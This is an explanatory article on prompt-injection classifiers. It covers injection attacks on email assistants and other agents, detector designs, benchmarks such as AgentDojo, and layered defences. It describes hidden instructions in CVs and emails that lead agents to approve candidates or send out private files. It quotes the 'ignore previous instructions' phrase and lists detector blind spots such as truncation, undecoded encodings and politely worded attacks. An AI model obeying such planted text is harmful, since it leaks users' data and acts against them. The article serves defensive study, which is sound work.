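# How well prompt-injection classifiers protect applications with structural flaws

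## What prompt injection is and where a classifier stands

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It affects applications built on language models, such as translation services, recruiting software and email assistants. Many developers respond by adding a classifier, a program that scores a text for signs of an attack and blocks it when the score reaches a threshold. Researchers and vendors also call these programs detectors, filters or guardrails. The protection a classifier gives depends on how well it recognises attacks and on what the application allows a hijacked model to do, which the classifier cannot change.

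### One sequence of tokens

A developer who builds on a language model writes its instructions in ordinary language, and the application adds the text the model is to work on. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) noted that programmers did this by joining strings, such as a fixed instruction to translate and the customer's text. A present-day assistant joins many more pieces, including tool descriptions, the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, and any emails or web pages that the tools have returned. Software splits the combined text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number. The model receives a single list of integers and computes which token is likely to come next. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the subject, points out that the difference between instructions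 and other text disappears in that list.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older weakness in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and a carelessly written application pastes it into a command that the database executes. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never runs the contents as code. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model uses all of its input the same way, to predict the next token.

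Model makers use special tags to mark the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool output and the model's own reasoning in the sequence, and they train the model to give each a different authority. For instance, the model should use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. This training has some effect. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, had agents summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload a secret file, and ordinary injections succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one of the models.

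The tags are still only one of several cues, and the model doesn't have to follow them. To measure this, Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When a whole conversation was then wrapped in user tags, the probes still gave passages written in the style of a model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. In a further 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attack success rose from 2% where the measured confusion of roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A model's separation of instructions from data is thus a learned tendency, which an attacker can work against by writing in the right style.

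### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer of a translation service submits a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and print a phrase the customer chose, and the model prints the phrase instead of translating the line.

An attacker can inject a prompt indirectly, without access to the application, by planting text in content that the model will read for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model treats the sentence as an instruction.

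Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's own safety training. For example, a user might wrap a forbidden request in fiction, hoping the model will answer it. This is jailbreaking whether or not a developer has built an application around the model.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats it as one, while Willison (2024) objects to conflating the two. Willison's definition of prompt injection, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application to combine trusted and untrusted text. This narrower usage is more helpful for judging classifiers. A jailbreak is usually a request for something objectionable, which a filter can look for, but an injected email may contain only a request to forward a document, which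 users make every day.

The weakness became widely known in September 2022. Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had reported it to OpenAI that May, and a Twitter user had used the phrase "prompt-injection" the same month. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples against OpenAI's GPT-3, including the translation trick, and a day later Willison proposed the name, by analogy with SQL injection. People then mostly assumed that the attacker would be the one typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped that assumption and described the indirect form, which they demonstrated against Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own applications built on GPT-4. They named email assistants as a target. An assistant that reads mail will take in the attacker's text, and if it can also send mail, it can spread that text to other inboxes, as a computer worm does.

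### An email assistant, step by step

An email assistant with tools to read a user's mail, search their files and send messages is an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. According to a 2026 report by the firm Menlo, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email.

The assistant's input consists of the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, and the text of every email and file that the tools return. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Dana's last email about the budget and send Dana the document mentioned in that email.

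| Step | What happens | Who may have written the text | What a classifier could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application joins the developer's instructions and the user's request and passes them to the model | Developer, user | The request |
| 2 | The model calls the mail tool, and the application adds the emails it finds | Anyone who has the user's address | Each email, before it enters the input |
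| 3 | The model calls the file search, and the application adds the matching files | The user, colleagues, outsiders whose attachments the user saved | Each file, before it enters the input |
| 4 | The model composes a call to the sending tool, with recipient, message and attachment | The model, swayed by everything above | The call, before the application executes it |
| 5 | The model reports back to the user | The model | The reply |

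Steps 1 to 3 contain the request boundary, the point at which text enters the model's input. A classifier there has to judge text before the model processes it. At steps 4 and 5, text is leaving the model, and a check can take into account what the model is about to do. The classifier's placement matters a good deal. Greshake and colleagues observed in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved content. In the email assistant, filtering only the user's request would leave open step 2, where strangers' text comes in.

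Now suppose the mail search also returns an outsider's message containing instructions to find salary files and send them to an outside address. If a classifier at step 2 scores the message above its threshold, the application can drop the message or stop the task. If the classifier misses it and the model follows the instructions, the file search and the sending both run with the user's full rights.

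Attackers have begun to write such messages. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a lure for the human reader. TechRadar describes a test in which researchers at Salt Labs sent email to Manus, a commercial agent that they had connected to Gmail. Manus recognised the first injection as malicious and interrupted it. A disguised version ran the researchers' harmless code inside the agent's environment, and the owner received a warning only afterwards. A fix has since closed that route.

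Security researchers would say the email assistant has a structural vulnerability, a flaw in how an application grants access and trust that any text that sways the model can exploit. Its developer allows it to read private files and send mail in response to any text it has read. A classifier may block a thousand hostile emails, but the permission remains, and the next email that gets through can use it. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The request about Dana's document needs all three, so the developer cannot remove a tool and keep the product. The stakes have also risen since the translation trick. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, said in a conference talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that a successful injection used to produce a bad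 answer and can now set off a chain of real actions.

### Four measures and a test bed

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 200 emails that contain injections and 5,000 that do not, and the classifier flags 180 of the hostile emails and 50 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate (also called recall or the true-positive rate) is the share of attacks it flags, here 180/200, or 90%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, here 50/5,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

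These two figures describe the classifier alone, and two more describe the whole application. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 20 of 200 hostile emails get past the classifier and the model follows the instructions in six of them, the rate is 6/200, or 3%. A 90% detection rate can therefore lead to very different levels of harm, depending on how readily the model follows the instructions that get through and what its tools let it do. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. False positives reduce it, because a task may depend on a blocked email.

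Many studies measure attack success rate and utility with *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of four simulated workplaces with tools, data and attackers. They cover office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. The office environment, Workspace, closely resembles the email assistant. It has 24 tools for mail, calendar and a cloud drive, 40 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and six injection tasks, such as sending a security code to the attacker's address. Pairing every user task with every injection task gives 240 test cases in Workspace and 629 across the four environments. Debenedetti and colleagues put the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment to determine whether the user's task was completed and whether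 the attacker's was. They avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo measured utility both with and without attacks. A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists injection. In the first results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo can partly address this by also giving the agent the injection task as an ordinary request, which shows whether the agent can do it at all.

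Debenedetti and colleagues also ran a classifier on every tool output of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and aborted the task whenever it flagged something. Attack success fell to about 8%, but the classifier raised so many false alarms that utility dropped significantly. They tested another defence that lets the agent use only the tools its task requires, but in 17% of cases those tools were enough to carry out the attack as well. The request about Dana's document would be one of those cases.

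The models in that first study are now old, but researchers still use AgentDojo, which has grown to more than 900 combinations of user task and attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers. AgentDojo was designed for researchers to add new attacks written against particular defences, so a score on it depends heavily on which attacks the testers ran.

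### Three positions

Researchers and developers disagree about where to focus their efforts against prompt injection. Some would filter text with a classifier at the request boundary, which they think stops enough attacks with little enough overhead to be worth having as one layer among several. Others would place a control between the model and its tools to check whether each call fits what the user wanted. Still others, including David C, would redesign the application so that fixed rules outside the model limit the damage even when an injection succeeds.

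## How a classifier decides that a text is an attack

A filter at the request boundary has to decide whether an email is an attack. It usually does this with a small language model that outputs a score between 0 and 1 rather than text. According to *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for such detectors, the classifier receives one string at a time, keeps no record of earlier requests, and gets no information about what the protected model does with the text afterwards.

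### From text to score

Suppose the email assistant fetches a message, and a classifier checks it before it enters the model's input. Software first turns the message into numbered tokens, as it does for the assistant's own model. An encoder, a neural network that processes a whole text at once, then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the others, so "ignore" ends up with a different vector in a question about a software warning than in an order to a chatbot.

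Meta, the security company Protect AI and others have built detectors on DeBERTa, a family of encoders from Microsoft. DeBERTa puts a marker in front of the text, and the marker's vector after the last layer stands for the text as a whole. Call that vector h(x), where x is the text. In the base-sized model it has 768 numbers. A final layer turns it into the score:

s(x) = sigmoid(w·h(x) + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

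Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h(x), and w·h(x) means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products. The bias b is a constant added to that sum. The sigmoid function converts the total to the score s(x), which is between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a large positive total gives a score close to 1, and a large negative total gives a score close to 0. The application blocks the text if s(x) is at or above the threshold.

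Many released classifiers have two outputs, one for "harmless" and one for "attack", and report the label with the larger output. This is the same calculation, with the difference between the two outputs as the total and 0.5 as the threshold. In the documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for example, a short greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt attack scores 1.000.

A classifier's score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of an attack. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa model five times, changing only the random seed, and the threshold that worked best on their validation texts ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

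### A toy model with three words

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a model without an encoder. In this example, h(x) consists of three counts, one each for the words "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" in the text. Their weights are 2, 1.5 and 2.5, and the bias is −4.

| Text | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The best-known attack phrase, which contains each word once | −4 + 2 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 2 | 0.88 |
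| A security memo that quotes the phrase once, as a warning to staff | −4 + 2 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 2 | 0.88 |
| A harmless note about the previous instructions for expense claims | −4 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 0 | 0.50 |
| An attack phrased as a polite office note, with none of the words | −4 | 0.02 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the application blocks the first three texts and lets the fourth through. A threshold of 0.6 would also let the note about expenses through, but no threshold can block the attack phrase without also blocking the memo. If the memo quoted the phrase twice, it would score above 0.99, well above the attack phrase. The polite note has the lowest score the model can give, so a threshold low enough to catch it would block every email in the inbox.

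Shire and Kim included a full-sized version of this model among their detectors. It counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, gives less weight to those that appear in most texts, and applies the same formula. An encoder has an advantage over it because the encoder's h(x) depends on word order and context, so the memo and the attack can have different vectors. Whether those vectors are far enough apart depends on the training.

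### Where the weights come from

To train a classifier, a developer collects texts and labels each attack 1 and each harmless text 0. The developer usually starts from an encoder that has already learned general patterns of language, adds the final layer, and adjusts the weights of both until the scores are close to the labels. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log s(x) for an attack and −log(1 − s(x)) for a harmless text. The loss is near zero when the score is close to the correct label and becomes very large as the score approaches the wrong one.

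In the toy model, each training text changes every word's weight in proportion to the label minus the score, multiplied by the word's count. The bias changes in proportion to the label minus the score alone. Suppose the developer adds the security memo to the training set with the label 0. The difference is 0 − 0.88, so training lowers all three weights and the bias. The attack phrase has the same word counts as the memo, so its score falls by exactly as much. If the developer adds the polite note with the label 1, the difference is nearly +1, but the note contains none of the model's words. Only the bias rises, which raises the score of every other text as well.

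With millions of weights to adjust, an encoder can detect subtler differences between attacks and harmless texts. But it still learns whatever distinguishes the two in its training data, so the make-up of that data matters a good deal.

Shire and Kim's collection is fairly typical. Its 18,363 attacks are examples from three public datasets and variants that a language model wrote. Of these attacks, 29% explicitly order the model to disregard earlier instructions, and 24% build a false context without such an order. The rest use role play, requests for protected information, text planted in tool data, or encodings. The 16,637 harmless texts are mostly paraphrased requests to chatbots, from public sets such as Stanford's Alpaca. These requests are rather different from the invoices, newsletters and meeting notes that an email assistant reads.

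Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, combined 20 public datasets into 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Some formats common in attacks, such as CSV files, were rare in the data, so they had a language model write 435 extra injections in 17 formats, including email. These made up under 3% of the injections. Model cards, the documents that accompany released models, describe similar mixtures. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists 22 public datasets by licence, and the company added injections based on research papers, security competitions and user feedback. According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the company mixed public datasets with synthetic injections and attacks its staff had devised against earlier versions.

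All of these developers trained their classifiers on existing attacks. The harmless examples in the training data create a second problem, because a single word can be enough to distinguish them from the attacks. Li and Liu gave Protect AI's detector a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, and it flagged the question as an injection. They examined the attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each token, and found them extremely concentrated on the word "ignore". In effect, the encoder had learned something close to the toy model's rule, even though it could have used the rest of the sentence.

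A classifier can also learn to use a text's format as a shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used a set of public collections, six of which contained only attacks and five only harmless texts. Any feature that identifies one of these collections also reveals the label. One of the harmless collections consisted of emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier could learn to treat anything that looks like an ordinary email as safe. Fomin found that a program could tell which collection a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Classifiers trained on such mixtures score almost perfectly on new texts from the same collections but noticeably worse on a collection left out of training.

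Developers have tried to correct these biases. Li and Liu fed every token in the vocabulary to their trained classifier, one at a time. A lone token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of these tokens, and added the texts to the training data. This check needs no test set of tricky harmless texts, but it can only find biases against single tokens.

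Meta instead changed the training loss, adding a penalty for certain extreme internal values on harmless prompts, to keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Meta says this change makes texts similar to known injections reliably score highest, even among unfamiliar data. This is useful, but a high score still reflects similarity to known injections, and Meta describes the classifiers as focusing on "explicit, known attack patterns".

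### Rules, look-ups and language models as judges

An encoder with a final layer is the most common design, but older and simpler ones exist. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a paper on the open-source detector prompt-shield, Munirathinam (2026) found that widely used open-source tools combine fine-tuned classifiers with keyword rules and similarity look-ups.

Keyword rules are lists of words and text patterns. The rule-based detector in Shire and Kim's benchmark covers phrases that override instructions, attempts to extract the developer's prompt, invitations to play a role, and signs of encoding. One match flags a text, with no score or weighting. Rules run fast and a developer can see why one fired, but an attacker can avoid them by choosing other words. Munirathinam ran prompt-shield's rules on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks with an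 explicit override, but only 35–45% of subtle indirect injections without such keywords.

A similarity look-up compares a text's vector with stored vectors of past attacks and flags the text if any of them is close enough. This catches rewordings that a fixed pattern would miss, but it can't recognise an attack unlike anything in the store. Munirathinam borrowed a method that biologists use to align DNA sequences, so that a rule can match a phrase even after an attacker has swapped in synonyms or inserted filler words. The method found many more of the attacks in one public dataset, but it added ten false alarms on a set of 339 harmless texts that contain suspicious words.

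A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is an injection. Wu and Maslowski (2025) tried this in *CourtGuard* with three models small enough to run on a local computer, giving all three the same instructions. The test set included 5,000 emails from a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Google's Gemma, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), flagged 96% of them, while Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini flagged 17%. Phi-4-mini did better on harmless texts with suspicious words, correctly passing 99% of them compared with Gemma's 58%. Swapping the model thus had much the same effect as moving a threshold, except that the developer can't make the change in small steps.

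Wu and Maslowski also built a version with three roles, in which one model argues that the text is harmless, another argues that it is an attack, and a third gives the verdict. With Gemma in all three roles, the share of harmless texts it passed rose from 58% to 74%, but the share of attack emails it caught fell from 96% to 74%. They concluded that the single judge was the better detector overall.

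A judge can draw on much broader knowledge of language than a small encoder, and may notice that a polite note contains an odd request. But it is slow. Wu and Maslowski report that a verdict can take several seconds on local hardware, whereas Meta gives 92 milliseconds for the larger of its two classifiers on a data-centre chip. Wu and Maslowski suggest running the judge alongside the application, which works only if the application changes nothing before the verdict arrives. The email assistant could keep searching, but would have to wait for the verdict before sending anything. An injection may also sway the judge, and AgentDojo avoided using language models for scoring because of the same risk.

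### Probes inside the protected model

A classifier can also use the computations of the model it protects. The probes that Ye and colleagues used to measure role confusion work this way, and Fomin trained similar ones to detect attacks. When the protected model processes a text, it produces a vector of activations at every token in every layer. Fomin's main probe takes the vector from the last layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message, and applies the formula above to it. The protected model serves as the encoder, so only w and b need training.

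A probe adds very little computation, because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. It can also use the whole input, including the tool descriptions. Fomin notes that text-only classifiers such as Meta's can't receive those descriptions. But the model has to process the text before the probe can judge it, so the application must wait for the probe's result before it executes any tool call. The developer also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out models over the internet don't usually provide.

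Small design choices can greatly change a probe's accuracy. On a dataset of email injections that Fomin had left out of training, the probe was right 71% of the time when it used the last token of the user's message, but 29% of the time when it used the last of the formatting tokens that follow. Probes learn from the same public datasets as other classifiers and pick up similar shortcuts. Of the most influential features that Fomin examined, 28% to 44%, depending on the model, owed their predictive value to particular datasets.

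### A dummy task as a tripwire

DataSentinel, a detector that Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, tests how a text affects a language model instead of examining the text itself. It tells a separate language model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows, then appends the email being checked. If the model's reply contains the string, the email passes. If the string is missing, the email has probably diverted the model from its task, and the detector flags it.

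This test can catch an attack that contains no suspicious words. It might well flag the polite office note, if the model follows the note instead of repeating the string. But ordinary emails also contain requests, such as to reply by Friday, and the model has to repeat the string despite all of them.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained the model specially, in what Munirathinam describes as a game between attacker and defender. The attacker revises injections so that the model still outputs the string, and the defender adjusts the model so that it drops the string when the text contains an injection but not when the text is clean. This training makes the model easy for injections to distract, which would be a defect in an assistant but is useful in a detector. The detector tests a text only on its own model, so a text that doesn't distract that model may still hijack the assistant's.

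### Five products

The five products below, three free downloads and two hosted services, are all meant to be placed in front of a language model or around it. Li and Liu's detector is now called PIGuard, the name used in the final version of the work, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| Maker | Product | Type and size | Input length | What it inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Prompt Guard 2 | DeBERTa encoders with 86 million or 22 million parameters | 512 tokens | Any text the developer submits |
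| Protect AI | deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2 | DeBERTa encoder with about 185 million parameters | 512 tokens in the sample code | English text, except developers' own instructions |
| Li and colleagues | PIGuard | DeBERTa encoder with about 184 million parameters | Sample code cuts off long text | Any text the developer submits |
| Google Cloud | Model Armor | Hosted service, design and size undisclosed | 65,536 tokens | Prompts, responses, documents and images |
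| Microsoft | Prompt Shields | Hosted classification models, size undisclosed | 10,000 characters | User prompts and, separately, documents and tool responses |

The three downloadable classifiers differ less in size than their reported parameter counts do. Meta counts only the encoder's layers, while Wu and Maslowski's figure for Protect AI's detector and the figure on the *InjecGuard* project page also include the table that holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. All three are fast because they are much smaller than Gemma, which has 12 billion parameters.

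Differences in input length matter more for the email assistant. Protect AI's sample code cuts text off after 512 tokens, so if a developer copied it unchanged, the classifier would never score an injection near the end of a 3,000-token thread. Meta advises splitting long text into segments and scanning them in parallel, which would take six scans for this thread. That covers the whole thread, but it gives the classifier six chances to raise a false alarm, and if an attack straddles two segments, no single scan includes all of it.

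According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, Prompt Shields accepts up to 10,000 characters for a prompt and another 10,000 in total for up to five documents. That page dates from the product's preview period, but the documentation for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many models, lists the same 10,000-character limit per request in *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*. LiteLLM splits longer prompts into pieces and stops at the first one that triggers the filter.

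Model Armor could take the whole thread at once. If an input is over its limit, Google Cloud says the filter still reports an attack if it finds one, and otherwise returns a code meaning that it skipped detection. A developer has to handle that code separately, because an application that blocks only when an attack is reported would treat the unchecked text as safe.

Model Armor also covers the widest range of material. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, it extracts text from PDFs and from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and it can screen images, though not images embedded in files. It examines each prompt and response on its own, without the earlier conversation, and it doesn't decode Base64 or similar encodings. The developer picks one of three confidence levels instead of setting a numerical threshold. Model Armor then returns a verdict, and the calling application has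 to do the blocking.

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes one check for attacks by users and another for attacks by outsiders through documents such as emails. The check on user prompts looks for attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation turns, role play and encodings. Developers can also run the document check on whatever a tool returns, which covers step 2 in the email assistant. They have to switch it on for tool responses, and Microsoft still labels that option a preview feature in its overview of the guardrail system.

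Classifier makers also disagree about what counts as an attack. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or likely to work. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". A classifier that applies the current definition correctly will therefore not flag an attack written as a polite office note.

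Microsoft's document check covers a broader range of attacks, including commands to access or steal data, defraud the user, or falsify information. One of Microsoft's examples is a planted request to publish a false company announcement, with no mention of earlier instructions. To catch such a request, the classifier has to distinguish it from the many legitimate requests that arrive by email.

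## The case for classifiers as one layer of defence

Meta uses Prompt Guard 2 in production even though, by the company's own definition, it should let through an attack written as a polite office note. The classifier is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail system for agents, which also includes AlignmentCheck, a language model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and CodeShield, which looks for insecure code. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) call the system a "final layer of defense" and argue that agents need one because nobody has a deterministic solution, meaning one that works every time, whatever the text contains.

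Other large developers don't offer their classifiers as a guarantee either. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five defences for its Gemini models, starting with a classifier for emails and files. They are meant to make attacks harder and more expensive. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses Prompt Shields alongside hardened developer instructions and spotlighting, a technique that sets untrusted text apart for the model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers still have several practical reasons to use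 a classifier.

### What a developer gains

The developer of the email assistant probably rents its model from another company and can't retrain it, and the product needs all of its tools. The developer can add a classifier without changing the model or the tools, because the classifier only has to run between the mail tool and the model. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *PromptArmor* for their filter, which developers can add to an existing agent without altering the agent.

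Redesigning an application usually takes longer than adding a classifier. Chennabasappa and colleagues say that CaMeL, a design that limits what an agent can do even after an injection, requires someone to write security policies in advance and is hard to generalise across varied deployments. A company with a dozen assistants already in use could put a classifier in front of all of them while it works on a redesign.

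Small classifiers also add little delay. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 takes about 19 milliseconds to scan 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, so it could scan a 3,000-token email thread, split into six segments, in just over a tenth of a second. AlignmentCheck is much slower. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, it took 0.9 seconds to review one of the agent's steps and 1.5 seconds to review the next. To keep injections from influencing AlignmentCheck, Meta's team withholds tool outputs from it and recommends scanning the rest of its input with Prompt Guard. The small classifier is therefore useful even in a system with a more capable check.

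A provider can update a classifier centrally, as Gavish describes Google doing for Workspace, its office suite. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, reproduces them, and generates variants to retrain its classifiers. Retraining takes time, so in urgent cases a central policy engine can apply a "point fix", such as a text pattern that blocks the new attack. Google measures a new defence's effect by simulating attacks on applications such as Gmail with the defence on and off, though Gavish gives no attack success rates.

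Classifiers also leave a record of attempted attacks. When one of its defences stops an injection, Google shows the user a notice that links to an explanation, so they can watch for similar attacks. Microsoft has connected Prompt Shields to Defender for Cloud, its security monitoring service. A developer who only restricted the assistant's tools would find out about an injection if the model attempted a forbidden call, but not if the model ignored it.

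### How much protection the layers add

Suppose 3% of attacks on the email assistant succeed despite its classifier. A further check that misses 20% of attacks would reduce the rate to 0.6%, provided each layer misses attacks independently. If an unusual injection tends to get past every layer, the combined protection is weaker.

LlamaFirewall's results help show how far the assumption holds. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran their scanners, message by message, over recordings of ten language models working through AgentDojo's tasks, once without attacks and once with an injection disguised as an important message. If a scanner flagged a run in which the attack had succeeded, they counted the attack as stopped. If it flagged a harmless run in which the agent had completed the task, they counted the task as failed.

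Without any scanner, attacks succeeded in 17.6% of cases, and the agents completed 47.7% of the harmless tasks. Prompt Guard 2 reduced attack success to 7.5% and lowered task completion only slightly, to 47.0%. AlignmentCheck alone reduced attack success to 2.9%, but task completion fell to 43.1%. With both, attack success was 1.75% and task completion was 42.7%.

If the two scanners had missed attacks independently, the combined attack success rate would have been about 1.2%. Prompt Guard stopped 57% of the successful attacks when it worked alone, but only 39% of those that AlignmentCheck had missed, so the two scanners tended somewhat to miss the same attacks. Adding Prompt Guard still stopped a good share of the remaining attacks, with almost no further loss of utility.

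These figures probably overstate how well both scanners work. The attack texts all came from one well-known template, and Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks. The scoring also counted a flag at any point in a recording as a successful defence, but in a working email assistant, a flag raised after the message has been sent is too late. Late flags are a bigger problem for AlignmentCheck, which checks the agent's behaviour, than for Prompt Guard, which can flag the injected text before the model reads it.

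### Cutting out the injection

PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model as its classifier and is designed to stop the attack while letting the agent finish its task. Before the agent reads a tool's output, PromptArmor prompts the model to check the text for an injection and copy out any injected passage. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software searches for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them. It deletes the matching passage and gives the rest to the agent. If Dana's email about the budget had a planted instruction at the bottom, the assistant could still read about the budget.

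Shi and colleagues tested this on all 629 of AgentDojo's original attack cases, using an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used four attack templates: an order to disregard earlier instructions, a fake system message, a message marked as important, and a version of that message that also names the user and the model. They counted an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four worked. This stricter scoring helps explain why their undefended attack success rate was so much higher than LlamaFirewall's.

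| Defence | Clean tool outputs flagged | Injected outputs missed | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| Protect AI's detector | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
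| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |

With the newer models, the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence, because the injections no longer distracted it. GPT-4.1 was also good at recognising injections that it would often have followed as an agent. Looking for an attack is evidently quite different from ignoring one while doing another task.

The choice of classifier matters a great deal. Protect AI's detector reduced attack success by about two thirds, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no defence. Small general-purpose models did badly too. Alibaba's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 flagged 63% of clean outputs. When Shi and colleagues let it reason first, it missed 76% of attacks instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors with or without reasoning. A developer who wants PromptArmor's accuracy therefore has to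 run a fairly large model on every tool output, and loses much of the speed that makes small classifiers attractive.

The guardrail model might have done so well because it had seen the benchmark during training. To test this, Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue the openings of AgentDojo's texts. Only 3.5% of the continuations were close enough to the originals to suggest memorisation. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the benchmark, but it could still have seen the four attack templates in training, since they are popular. In the same study, an automated attacker that revised its templates against PromptArmor succeeded only 0.34% of the time. Shi and colleagues are more confident than Meta's team and recommend PromptArmor as a standard baseline for judging new defences, but they also suggest combining it with restrictions on the agent.

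### Anthropic's figures with and without safeguards

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its Claude models with and without added safeguards, which show fairly directly how much the safeguards contribute. In a test of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets the model act on web pages, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and let it combine techniques known to work. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's first release reduced this only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

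Results for three other Claude models were similar. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 12–14% without safeguards, about 11% with the original safeguards, and about 2% with the improved ones. According to PYMNTS, the company had improved both its classifiers and the way the extension intervenes. These figures are good evidence that safeguards can help a lot, but also that a company can release safeguards that hardly help. A developer would need a comparison like this to know which kind they had.

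The benefit also depends on what the agent does and how long the attacker persists. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. In one coding environment, all 200 attempts failed without any safeguards, so a classifier could not have lowered the success rate. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%.

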